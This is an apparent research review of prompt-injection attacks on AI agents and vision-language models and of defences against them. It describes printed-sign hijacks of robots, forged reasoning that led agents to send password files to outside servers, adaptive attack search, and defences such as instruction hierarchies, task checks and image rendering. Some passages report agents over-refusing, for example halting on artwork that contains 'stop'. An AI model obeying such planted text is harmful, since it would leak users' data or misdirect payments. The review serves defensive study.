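Attackers who use printed text need no gradients. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who cannot query the system and does not know what its user will ask. The attacker knows the assistant's name, prints a short instruction addressed to it, and leaves the text on a poster or paper bag where the camera will pass. In a small trial, four commercial assistants ignored a printed instruction addressed to someone else but obeyed the same instruction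 when it was addressed to them.

In simulated streets and houses, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of task and model, and up to 98%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%. On a real vehicle with a camera, success on navigation tasks ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. The ten models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. An attack counted as successful if a target word such as "stop" appeared in the output, so a model that only reported what the sign said would have counted as hijacked.

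The text had to be legible for the attack to work well. In the street scenes, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time when the paper bag or poster filled 13% of the picture. When it filled 3%, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, and human volunteers rated the writing close to unreadable. So for printed text, the optimists are right that the attack carries a meaning that someone else could notice.

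Noticing readable attack text in an image takes little effort. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested 20 such texts on a robot that sorts objects. Covering all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack. A second checking step stopped 85% to 100% of attacks, and a warning in the prompt stopped 75% to 100%.

But a robot that cannot read also misses warnings. In one test in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user asks a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note beside it warns that the paint is wet. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4o ignored the note and moved the rabbit. In another test, the agent refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the word "stop". The user wanted the agent to obey the note and ignore the artwork, but had written neither.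 A detector that only finds text in a scene cannot tell which text the agent should follow.

### Turning untrusted text into a picture

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian et al., 2026) uses the image channel as a defence. Software draws all text that tools return as black letters on a white page, and the model receives the picture instead of the text. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain text.

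The team expected models to read instructions in pictures perfectly well but be less likely to follow them, because developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with written examples, while pictures appear in training mostly as things to describe. To test this, they gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to answer in French or in German, with one as text and the other in a picture. The models followed each instruction nearly every time when it appeared alone. When the two conflicted, the models followed the text from 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 times (Kimi K2.6) as often as the picture.

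When the defender's software renders text as an image, an attacker who supplies the text still controls only the words. The software determines the pixels, so the attacker can't adjust them gradually, as the attack in *Image Hijacks* does.

The team tried adaptive attackers. One program used reinforcement learning to find short additions to an injection, and another used a language model to write and revise whole injections. Both optimised their attacks separately for text and for images. Seven paid experts, who could see the agent's replies and tool calls, also spent 144 hours attacking. The team then tested six models by replaying every attack found, on about 45 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo's banking setting. The table gives the share of pairs in which at least one attack worked.

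| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

The defence helped some cheaper models a great deal, one hardly at all, and the two strongest by about one pair each. The 97.6% figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from trials in which the team told the model not to ask for clarification. They did this because, with its normal prompt, the model resisted every attack in the reported trials, often by putting off payments that the request had not fully specified. All the attackers had black-box access, and the team assumed that they did not know how the software draws the text. A white-box attacker might do better.

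Reading images instead of text lowered agents' success on customer-service tasks by only about 1 to 2 percentage points. On programming tasks, the success rate of two of the three models fell by 9 to 10 points, because a code edit has to match the original character for character. The models also misread long numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 92.7% of items such as account numbers and web addresses exactly from images, compared with 100% from text, which is a serious problem for an assistant that pays invoices. Running the agents cost 26% to 55% more.

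The protection may not last. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 points more often. Training agents to work from screenshots may unintentionally have the same effect. The defence also does nothing for content that arrives as an image, such as a scanned invoice or a web agent's view of a page.

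### Which agents the argument still covers

The argument from detectable meaning still holds for an agent that receives only text, within the limits that attackers have found in text detectors. It also holds if the software renders that text as an image, because a detector can examine the words first.

For agents that receive pictures, the answer depends on who can optimise against the model. An attacker who shows a robot a printed sign relies on legible words, which software can extract and check. That check does not protect an agent that runs on an open model and accepts strangers' pictures, because a change of 4/255 in pixel values can carry a complete command. The measured rates come from older models, but the method does not depend on their age. Hidden commands have so far transferred poorly to closed models, while images altered to look like something else have transferred well, so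 the argument offers some reassurance in case A and very little in case B.

A developer can sometimes move an agent back into the safer group by giving it text instead of images. A web agent can work from the page's source text, and a separate program can convert a scan into text before the model gets it. Altered pixels might still make that program misread a digit, but a hidden instruction would have to appear in the converted text, where a detector could examine it. The agent would lose photographs, charts and anything else that can't be converted to text.

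## Whether models can reason about who wrote a text and what it is for

A detector can search the text extracted from a scan for instructions. A language model could in principle go further and infer who wrote an instruction, what authority that person has and what they want. An image classifier cannot do this, because it only maps pixels to labels and ordinary training does not teach it that someone might have altered the pixels on purpose. If a language model always recognised that the line about the inbox in case A came from the invoice and not from the user, it could ignore the line however the thief phrased it. The defender would then not need to describe the possible attacks in advance, which adversarial training requires.

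To reason about who wrote a text and what it is for, a model has to identify the source of each piece of text and then apply the right rule to that source. Most of the encouraging evidence is about applying rules, while the most discouraging evidence is about identifying sources.

### How developers teach models whose instructions count

The software around a model marks each part of its input as a standing instruction, a user message or a tool result. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to rank these sources, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's current order as system, developer, user, tool. The system message holds the model provider's rules, and the developer is whoever built the application. The text of an invoice ranks last because it arrives as a tool result.

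They also state the rule formally. Write $R_0$ for everything the model could answer, and $S_i$ for the answers that obey source *i*, counting down from the top. The answers still permitted after source *i* are

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i, \quad \text{unless nothing is left, in which case } R_i = R_{i-1}.$$

In words, a lower source gets its way only if the model can satisfy it without disobeying a higher one.

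Taken literally, this rule does not stop case A. The user wants the invoice paid and the planted line asks for the inbox. An agent can do both, so the rule treats the planted order as compatible with the user's request. Guo and colleagues plainly don't intend this, since they call tool results untrusted and want the model to ignore orders planted in them. But ranking sources only helps when their instructions conflict. To cover case A, a higher-ranked source must also tell the model to treat tool results only as information, or to do nothing the user has not asked for.

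Guo and colleagues train a model to rank instructions by their source. They use easy tasks so that a failure means the model followed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too hard. A typical task is to include a certain word in the answer or keep a PIN secret, and a short program checks whether the model did so. A second model, without safety training, writes a conflicting message from a lower-ranked source. It tries a draft on the model in training, sees the result of the check, and revises until it reaches a set limit. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model in training for obeying the higher-ranked source. In some tasks the password is not confidential and refusing counts as a failure, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing whenever a password came up.

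On GPT-5 Mini, this training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves a failure rate of about one in eight. The trained model also got the top score on OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, but that test uses fixed attacks that don't adapt to the model. Science and mathematics scores hardly changed. Chat answers got slightly worse, beating those of the older o1 model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

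Open models vary much more in how far they respect the ranking. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in a data format and answering in plain prose, with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's. Given only one of the instructions, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. Given both, they obeyed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Three models obeyed it less often than a control with both instructions in the user's message would predict, so putting an instruction in the system message made them less likely to follow it. In the Gemma 4 family, the ranking had more effect on larger models. These were conflicts between developer and user about style, not attacks by outsiders, but a model that ignores the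 ranking there gives no reason to expect better when the lower-ranked source is an outside document such as an invoice.

Academic groups have focused on a simpler division between instructions and data. StruQ reserves special markers for the boundary, deletes anything that resembles them from the data, and trains the model on examples in which the data contain a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, the forerunner of MetaSecAlign, trains the model to prefer a good answer to each such example over a bad one. Both did well against static attacks, but Nasr and colleagues then broke StruQ and MetaSecAlign with adaptive ones. One likely reason is that the training data let a model take shortcuts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models trained to separate roles often learned superficial cues instead.

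Markers only show where data begins and ends, so a model has to keep track of the boundary over thousands of tokens. Architectural separation instead labels every token. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Instructional segment embedding adds a second list that encodes the rank of the token's source, while ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle. An attacker who chooses the words in the data can't control the added list or the rotation.

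The evidence that this helps is still limited. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on a five-level hierarchy, with heavier penalties for violations near the top. Adding segment embeddings mainly changed how readily the model refused and did little to improve its accuracy in resolving conflicts. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested a defence that renders tool outputs as images, with mixed results. This also marks the source in a way that no wording can imitate.

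### More reasoning as a defence

A ranking does not help if the model fails to apply it to unfamiliar attacks. Zaremba and colleagues ran the first large test of whether extra reasoning helps with this. They varied how much intermediate reasoning OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini wrote out before answering. They did not train the models against the attacks, and the text prompts did not include information about the kind of attack to expect. Unlike adversarial training for images, longer reasoning does not require specifying the permitted attacks, and it improves ordinary performance instead of lowering it.

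Most of the tests used arithmetic because it makes it clear whether an attack has worked. The prompt contained a problem, a marked span of text and an instruction to ignore everything in that span. The attacker could write anything inside the span and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. Some attacks filled the span with dozens of worked examples that all showed the wrong behaviour. Others came from a second language model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures.

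In attacks that used worked examples, the success rate at any fixed level of attacker effort fell towards zero as the amount of reasoning increased. The rate could rise first, because with very little reasoning o1-mini sometimes failed to follow the attacker's pattern at all. One transcript shows the model reasoning about where text came from. Its reasoning first raised the option of answering 42, as 22 earlier examples had, but then identified those examples as part of the block it had to ignore, and it worked out the product correctly.

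The team also tried a much stronger, unrealistic attack, in which the attacker sets the numbers inside the model directly instead of choosing words. Without limits on those numbers, the attack soon succeeded nearly every time. With limits, more reasoning helped the model resist in nearly all tasks, but altering enough positions still defeated the model at the levels of reasoning tested.

The experiment closest to case A gave the model a hard factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a single fixed word. With more reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. The same happened when the planted text was in the last of several search results. These attacks were static, and the attacker could try harder only by repeating the instruction more often. The team did not change any facts on the page, so the result has no bearing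 on case B.

Reasoning helped much less when the rules were unclear. When the attacking model rewrote requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed the obvious bad intent, for example by turning a request for help with something illicit into a question about privacy tools. Answering that question may not violate OpenAI's policy, and Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between their grader and the policy. They compare the model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law but not to make up for an unclear one. These were jailbreaks, but agents face the same difficulty whenever a user has not spelled out what the agent may do.

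Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. For each level, the table shows how many attempts they needed to get an answer that broke the content policy, and what share of the prompts that succeeded at other levels also worked there.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
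| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attacks took twice as much work at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. This is a much weaker effect than in the arithmetic tests, where attack success rates were near zero, and the three middle levels hardly differ. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. These attacks were also jailbreaks, so the table shows how skilled people fare against longer reasoning in general, not how they would fare at injecting instructions through an invoice.

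Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. The red-teamers found a prompt that made the models reason less, which made them vulnerable again, as they were at low reasoning settings. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A defender can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning is harder to handle. Attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned far more about a prompt than its setting would predict, apparently because it had got stuck in an unproductive loop.

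Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can divide its input into separate parts, so that it can tell data from instructions and one rank of instruction from another.
2. Rules exist that settle what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to cases unlike those in its training.

They say their work addresses only the last condition and does not fully solve it. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt marked the untrusted span and told the model to ignore it, so the experimenters had largely met the other three conditions.

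### Two follow-ups on reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a token budget for the reasoning, adding a word to prompt the model to continue if it stopped early and making it answer when it reached the budget. Their injection test gave the model a main instruction and a document containing an unrelated instruction. As the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. So the benefit is not limited to OpenAI's models. But the attacks were static, and here too the prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the data, which the team credits for most of the gain.

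Their second finding concerns what happens inside the reasoning. If an attacker can read it, then anything harmful that the model writes on the way to a safe answer is already a leak. Suppose each token of reasoning has at least a small chance *p* of being something the model should not reveal. Then the chance that a chain of *L* tokens contains at least one such token is at least

$$1-(1-p)^{L}.$$

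If *p* is one in ten thousand, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The formula assumes that the risk never falls to zero, which is doubtful for a model that has settled on refusing. Still, the measurements moved in the predicted direction. When Wu and colleagues checked only the reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew.

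They acknowledge that visible reasoning matters little for prompt injection, because an attacker who wants the contents of an inbox gains nothing if the model considers the request at length and then declines. It does matter when the attacker wants secrets in the prompt or dangerous instructions, because he only needs to read them.

Some models call tools in the middle of their reasoning, so they may act on a bad idea that they would have dropped a moment later. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make tool calls inside their reasoning. The robustness of one of them, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no real tools, so the result only points to a possible risk, but it suggests that developers who want the benefit of longer reasoning should hold back any action until the model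 has finished.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, started from the weakest part of the OpenAI study, in which Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on photographs that other researchers had altered, by up to 16/255, to fool an earlier Google model. More reasoning generally improved o1's accuracy, but only slightly. According to McDonald and colleagues, the rate at which the images fooled it fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. So a model that can reason about attackers gained little from more reasoning when it misperceived the picture.

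Their explanation is that extra computation adds more robustness to a model already trained on something like the attack. They compared three versions of the open model LLaVA, with no, light and heavy adversarial training. Each model had to name an object's shape, colour or texture while a white-box attacker altered the image to force a wrong answer. To add computation, they repeated a correct description of the object in the prompt up to five times, with an instruction to rely on the text if it conflicted with the image. The attacker then needed an average of 7.4 steps instead of 6.2 to break the untrained model, and 63.2 instead of 25.4 to break the heavily trained one.

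A second test used the images that had fooled o1. The models first classified them directly and then after writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% |
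| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so the accuracies are not comparable between the groups. McDonald and colleagues count only the two trained models as having benefited, because only their gains were statistically significant at the 1% level. But without any adversarial training, LLaVA gained 6.5 points and Qwen gained 5, and the test had only 200 images, so the results support a difference of degree rather than a threshold. Most of the models were also small, and the study tested only attacks on images.

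The explanation applies only partly to text. Altered pixels distort what a model perceives, but a model can read a planted sentence in plain English correctly and still be wrong about who wrote it.

### Whether models infer the speaker from the style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) claim in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models routinely misjudge who wrote a text, and that prompt injection works because of this. They argue that a model infers the source of a text from how it sounds, and does not reliably use the markers that show where it came from. A command on a web page that sounds like a user therefore carries some of a user's authority.

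To measure this, they built what they call role probes. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passage in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer and tool result. They then trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the numbers the model computes for each token. The text was identical in all five versions, so the classifier could only learn what the markers do to those numbers. For any new token *t*, the probe gives a probability for each role. The probability that the token belongs to the user, which they call its "Userness", is

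$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal state at that token.

They first tested the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct markers and 83% with no markers. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so its style outweighed its label. They then placed the user's messages from 200 real conversations inside the markers for tool results, which is roughly the position of an injection. Across four open models, the messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text.

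Even an accurate probe does not prove that the model acts on the information the probe reads. When system and user messages conflicted, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B which one the model would follow, with up to 97% accuracy. Three methods separated the two outcomes well, but they identified directions inside the model that had little in common. Pushing the model's state along the most accurate direction barely changed its behaviour, while pushing it along an average of four less accurate ones raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%.

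However, Ye and colleagues also have behavioural evidence. They wrote fake reasoning in the style of the target model, arguing that some forbidden action was allowed, and placed it where an outsider could write. In a jailbreak test with 313 harmful requests, this raised compliance from at most 4% to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 family, and to over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. An absurd justification, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked almost as often as a plausible one (60% versus 63%). When another model rewrote the fake reasoning to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is the strongest result in the study, because the text lost most of its influence even though its content barely changed.

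They repeated the attack on agents. Each agent had to summarise one of 100 Wikipedia pages, and a hidden passage told it to find a file of passwords and keys and send it to an outside server. The plain order succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. With a paragraph of forged reasoning added, 56% to 70% of attempts succeeded on every model tested. (A language model judged success and counted an attempt to send the file, whether or not the file arrived.)

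Ordinary injections do not contain fake reasoning, so the team also placed a fixed command in 212 different templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by how strongly the command registered as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest. The relation also held among just the templates that contained the statement, so the statement alone does not explain it.

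*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* gives some outside support. It adapts the role probe to measure how much a planted text resembles a system message in two newer open models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. The score is the chance that the probe ranks an injection above a harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe scored 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for injections that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for those that failed. Successful attacks therefore look more like privileged text inside the model. A different signal, how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task, did better, scoring 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Role confusion may be only part of the mechanism.

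Ye and colleagues go further, concluding that models that resist injections do so by memorising familiar attacks, not by perceiving where the text came from. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this. They probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a model might keep the true label in a part of its state that the probe does not isolate. The rates of 0% to 2% for plain orders are also consistent with the label having a real but weak effect that a forgery can outweigh. Their evidence does show that the label had much less effect in these models than its designers intended.

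### Whether reasoning corrects a mistake about the speaker

More reasoning could help a model that has attributed a text to the wrong speaker only by leading it to check the attribution. Ye and colleagues ran all their attacks at the models' highest reasoning setting, and the forged reasoning still succeeded. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted that it must not upload secrets, but then treated the forged argument as its own and sent the file.

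In Zaremba and colleagues' transcript about the number 42, the prompt stated which span to ignore, and the model could return to that fact in the middle of its reasoning. Longer reasoning lowered the automated attacker's success rate in that study, even though some of the attacker's texts posed as system messages. In the web-page attack, by contrast, the model no longer treated the order as a stranger's, so the forged text did not need to overcome the model's judgement about strangers' orders. Reasoning is reliable when it starts from a correct and explicit statement of who wrote what, but it cannot be relied on to produce that statement, because it comes from the same internal state that the forgery has already affected.

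A model can recognise an injection and still fail to guard against it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps at which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had encountered an injection and an internal probe had detected it. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk and then took an action that did nothing to guard against it. In another 30.9%, it never discussed the risk. A larger model would presumably do better, but the result shows that recognition and resistance need to be tested separately.

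Developers can train models to resist imitation. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the trained model resisted messages falsely presented as coming from a higher-ranked source considerably better than the original model did. Ye and colleagues expect training to improve resistance to their own attack too, but they think it will not be enough. A model trained to treat text resembling its own reasoning as suspicious must treat its real reasoning the same way. Likewise, a model that treats every request to upload a file as an attack will refuse its user's legitimate requests. Ye and colleagues suggest applying role probes before and after such training to see whether the training has changed how the model represents the speaker or has only added one more pattern to avoid. That test would go far toward settling the argument, and it is easy to run for anyone who can inspect the model.

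There is some reason to expect progress. Labels have more effect in larger models, at least in the Gemma family, and Gemini 4 Argon held up far better than other models in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. Nobody outside Google can say whether Argon is better at working out who wrote a text or just recognises more known attacks. If it is better at working out who wrote a text, its robustness should carry over to new kinds of attack, as the optimistic case requires. Otherwise, new attacks will probably break it, as they broke most image defences.

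### What this means for the two invoices

In case A, the model can in principle get all the information it needs, because the software can mark the invoice as coming from a file and the user never mentioned the inbox. A model trained to rank its sources will usually ignore a plain order to forward the mail, and longer reasoning helps if the prompt states that nothing in an attachment is an instruction. The thief's best reply is to disguise who wrote the line, either as though the user had added it or as though the assistant had already considered the matter and approved it. Such forgeries defeated most of the 2025 models that Ye and colleagues tested. Newer models have probably been trained to resist them, but a thief can look for someone else to impersonate.

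In case B, there is no order to rank, so a model with a perfect grasp of roles would still pay the thief.

Asking what a text is for can give a model a reason to check it, which a ranking does not. A model can know that criminals send invoices with altered bank details, notice that an invoice would benefit whoever wrote it, and decide to verify the details. But honest suppliers change banks too, and more reasoning about the same page will not reveal who wrote the account number. The model still has to check the number against a source the thief did not write, or ask the user to phone the supplier.

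The thief can also combine the two methods by adding a note that the user has already confirmed the new account. If the model mistakes the note for the user's words, it will skip the check that would have exposed him.

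## Whether a narrow task makes attacks easier to recognise

Detectors and training in provenance both work on text that the attacker wrote. A defender can instead start from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. An assistant asked to pay one invoice needs only to open the attachment, look up the supplier and make a payment. Forwarding the inbox, as in case A, serves no part of that request, so it should stand out whether the attacker wrote the instruction in plain English, encrypted it or hid it in the pixels of a scan.

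The defender estimates *P*(*u*), the permitted set in the robustness condition, from the request *u* and checks each proposed action against it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* gives a reason to expect this to work against adaptive attackers. They can reword an injection until a detector misses it, but rewording doesn't change the request.

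### How a task check works

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early version. It runs alongside the agent and works in three steps.

1. A language model extracts the instructions in the user's messages and stores them as goals.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, or a tool returns text that contains an instruction, the model scores from 0 to 1 how much that step would contribute to each goal.
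3. The system adds up the scores. If the total is zero, it stops the call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals, so that the agent can try something else.

For a proposed step *e* and goals $t_1,\dots,t_k$, the check therefore fails when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} c(e,t_j) = 0,$$

where *c* is the model's score. The scores are graded because useful steps are often indirect. If the user wants to share a budget with colleagues, searching the recent files for it gets a medium score, since the search may not find it. The zero threshold lets such exploration through, but it also lets through anything the model finds even faintly relevant.

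The check only needs to decide whether an instruction serves the user's request, not whether it is harmful. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a user wants the preparation steps for one dish on a menu, and a line in the footer tells the assistant to add recipes and costs for every other dish. A detector that looks for harmful instructions would probably let this line pass, even though it does not serve the request.

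Jia and colleagues tested the check on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both agent and judge. The strongest of three attack texts succeeded in 47.69% of cases without a defence and 2.07% with the check. Under attack, the agent completed 69.79% of its users' tasks with the check and 50.08% without it. All three attacks were static, however, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks could defeat the check. The judge is a language model that receives the tool outputs, so an attacker can write text for the judge as well as for the agent.

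Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) describes a design for browser agents that gives the judge less to read. Google says this judge, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, checks each action after the agent has planned it and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, so a web page has little opportunity to influence it. The drawback is presumably that the critic cannot check the page for a good explanation of an unusual action. This account of how the critic works is Google's own.

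### Choosing the tools in advance

Another method, which needs less computation, removes tools before the agent starts. AgentDojo includes a tool filter that uses the request to identify which tools the task needs and withholds the rest. An assistant without a tool for sending mail cannot forward the inbox, whatever instructions the invoice contains. In Jia and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate from 47.69% to 6.84%.

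The filter does not help if the attacker needs the same tool as the user. It did worst in the banking setting, where attacks still succeeded 11.11% of the time. The Task Shield also did worst there, at 6.25%. This is probably because the user and the attacker both want a payment. *SecPO* (2026), which describes another way of training agents against injection, includes a similar test case in which the user asks for a refund on one damaged item and planted text asks for refunds in bulk. The agent needs the refund tool to carry out the user's request.

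A filter can also be wrong about what a task will need. On GPT-4o mini, the filter lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 68.04% to 61.86%. Chrome has a comparable restriction, which Google Cloud says limits the agent to websites relevant to the task.

### Training agents to check their own actions

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write out two checks in its reasoning before each action. The agent first looks for any instruction or attempt at redirection in the latest tool output, then verifies that every tool call it plans serves a goal the user authorised. It may use data from retrieved text to pursue that goal, but it may not adopt a new goal from that text.

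In training, an attacking model first searches for injections that work on the original agent, and the developer then retrains the agent on all the successful ones. The usual reward for retraining is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that gives up therefore gets the same score as one that obeys the attacker, and agents can learn to stop whenever a document looks suspicious. Another common method, training the agent to copy recorded good actions, can reduce performance on ordinary tasks even more. It cut the share of these tasks that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, completed from 40% to about 16%.

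To avoid this, the team also rewards individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. For each token *y* that the agent has written, the program calculates

$$r(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey it})},$$

using the agent's own probabilities with two different notes added to its input. A token gets a bonus if the agent would have been more likely to write it when warned, and a penalty if it would have been more likely to write it when told to obey. The agent thus learns which parts of its answer came from the attacker, and does not have to infer this from a single score for the whole task.

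### More attacks, weaker defence

The results depended heavily on which attacks went into the training collection. He and colleagues ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith (by Yin and colleagues), on 560 practice cases. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the cases and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The team retrained copies of each agent on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by copying good actions. They then tested the agents on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in training. The table shows in how many of the 40 cases the most successful attack worked, with collection sizes in brackets. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attack program.

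| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (4,282) | 19 (7,132) | 8 (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 (4,282) | 5 (7,132) | 1 (8,299) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (1,671) | 11 (1,783) | 4 (2,112) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 (1,671) | 8 (1,783) | 2 (2,112) |

In three of the four comparisons between the two published programs, the larger collection gave the weaker defence. This is weak evidence that a larger collection weakens the defence, because only the first row has a large gap and the two collections are nearly the same size on Llama. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of all and gave the best defence every time, so size alone does no harm.

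He and colleagues think the difference comes from how varied the attacks are. Attack programs tend to reuse whatever trick works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, and both published programs that reward variety measure only differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their program earned these rewards by changing the case of letters or adding irrelevant text. As a result, the agent trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

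PIPETTE's attack program instead has a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. It condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies and rebuilds the dictionary as training goes on. When a new injection succeeds, a second model grades how fully the known strategies explain it. The attacker's bonus is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = S \cdot (1 - E),$$

where *S* is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it did not, and *E* is the grade, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A successful attack of a familiar kind therefore earns almost no bonus, however fresh its wording.

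The dictionary is a rough substitute for the full description of permitted attacks that image researchers had, and it can only cover strategies that the attacker has found. He and colleagues have not compared the grades with human judgement, and they do not claim that lack of variety fully explains the result. The advice in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* is still sound. A company that buys an agent should ask how many distinct techniques the vendor tested, since a large count of successful attacks may come from repeating one technique.

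### How well the trained agents resisted

The next table shows results for the complete method. Each entry gives the rate before and after training. The static column is the average over five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases. In the adaptive column, a search program could rewrite its injection up to 248 times per case.

| Agent | Static attacks | Adaptive search, 40 weak spots | Ordinary tasks completed |
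|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | not tested | 61.9% → 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 92.5% → 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

The training barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. The largest change, on Qwen3-4B, was a gain of three tasks out of 97. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had already learned to rank instructions by source, but the search still succeeded against it in 37 of the 40 cases before this training. After the training, it succeeded in four.

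The adaptive figures could be too high or too low. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B in them, so the success rate on typical cases should be lower. But the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing about the defence. A more capable attacker could do much better, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Gemini 4 Argon. Nobody has tested these agents against a more capable attacker, or against one that knows about the two checks and writes injections to satisfy them.

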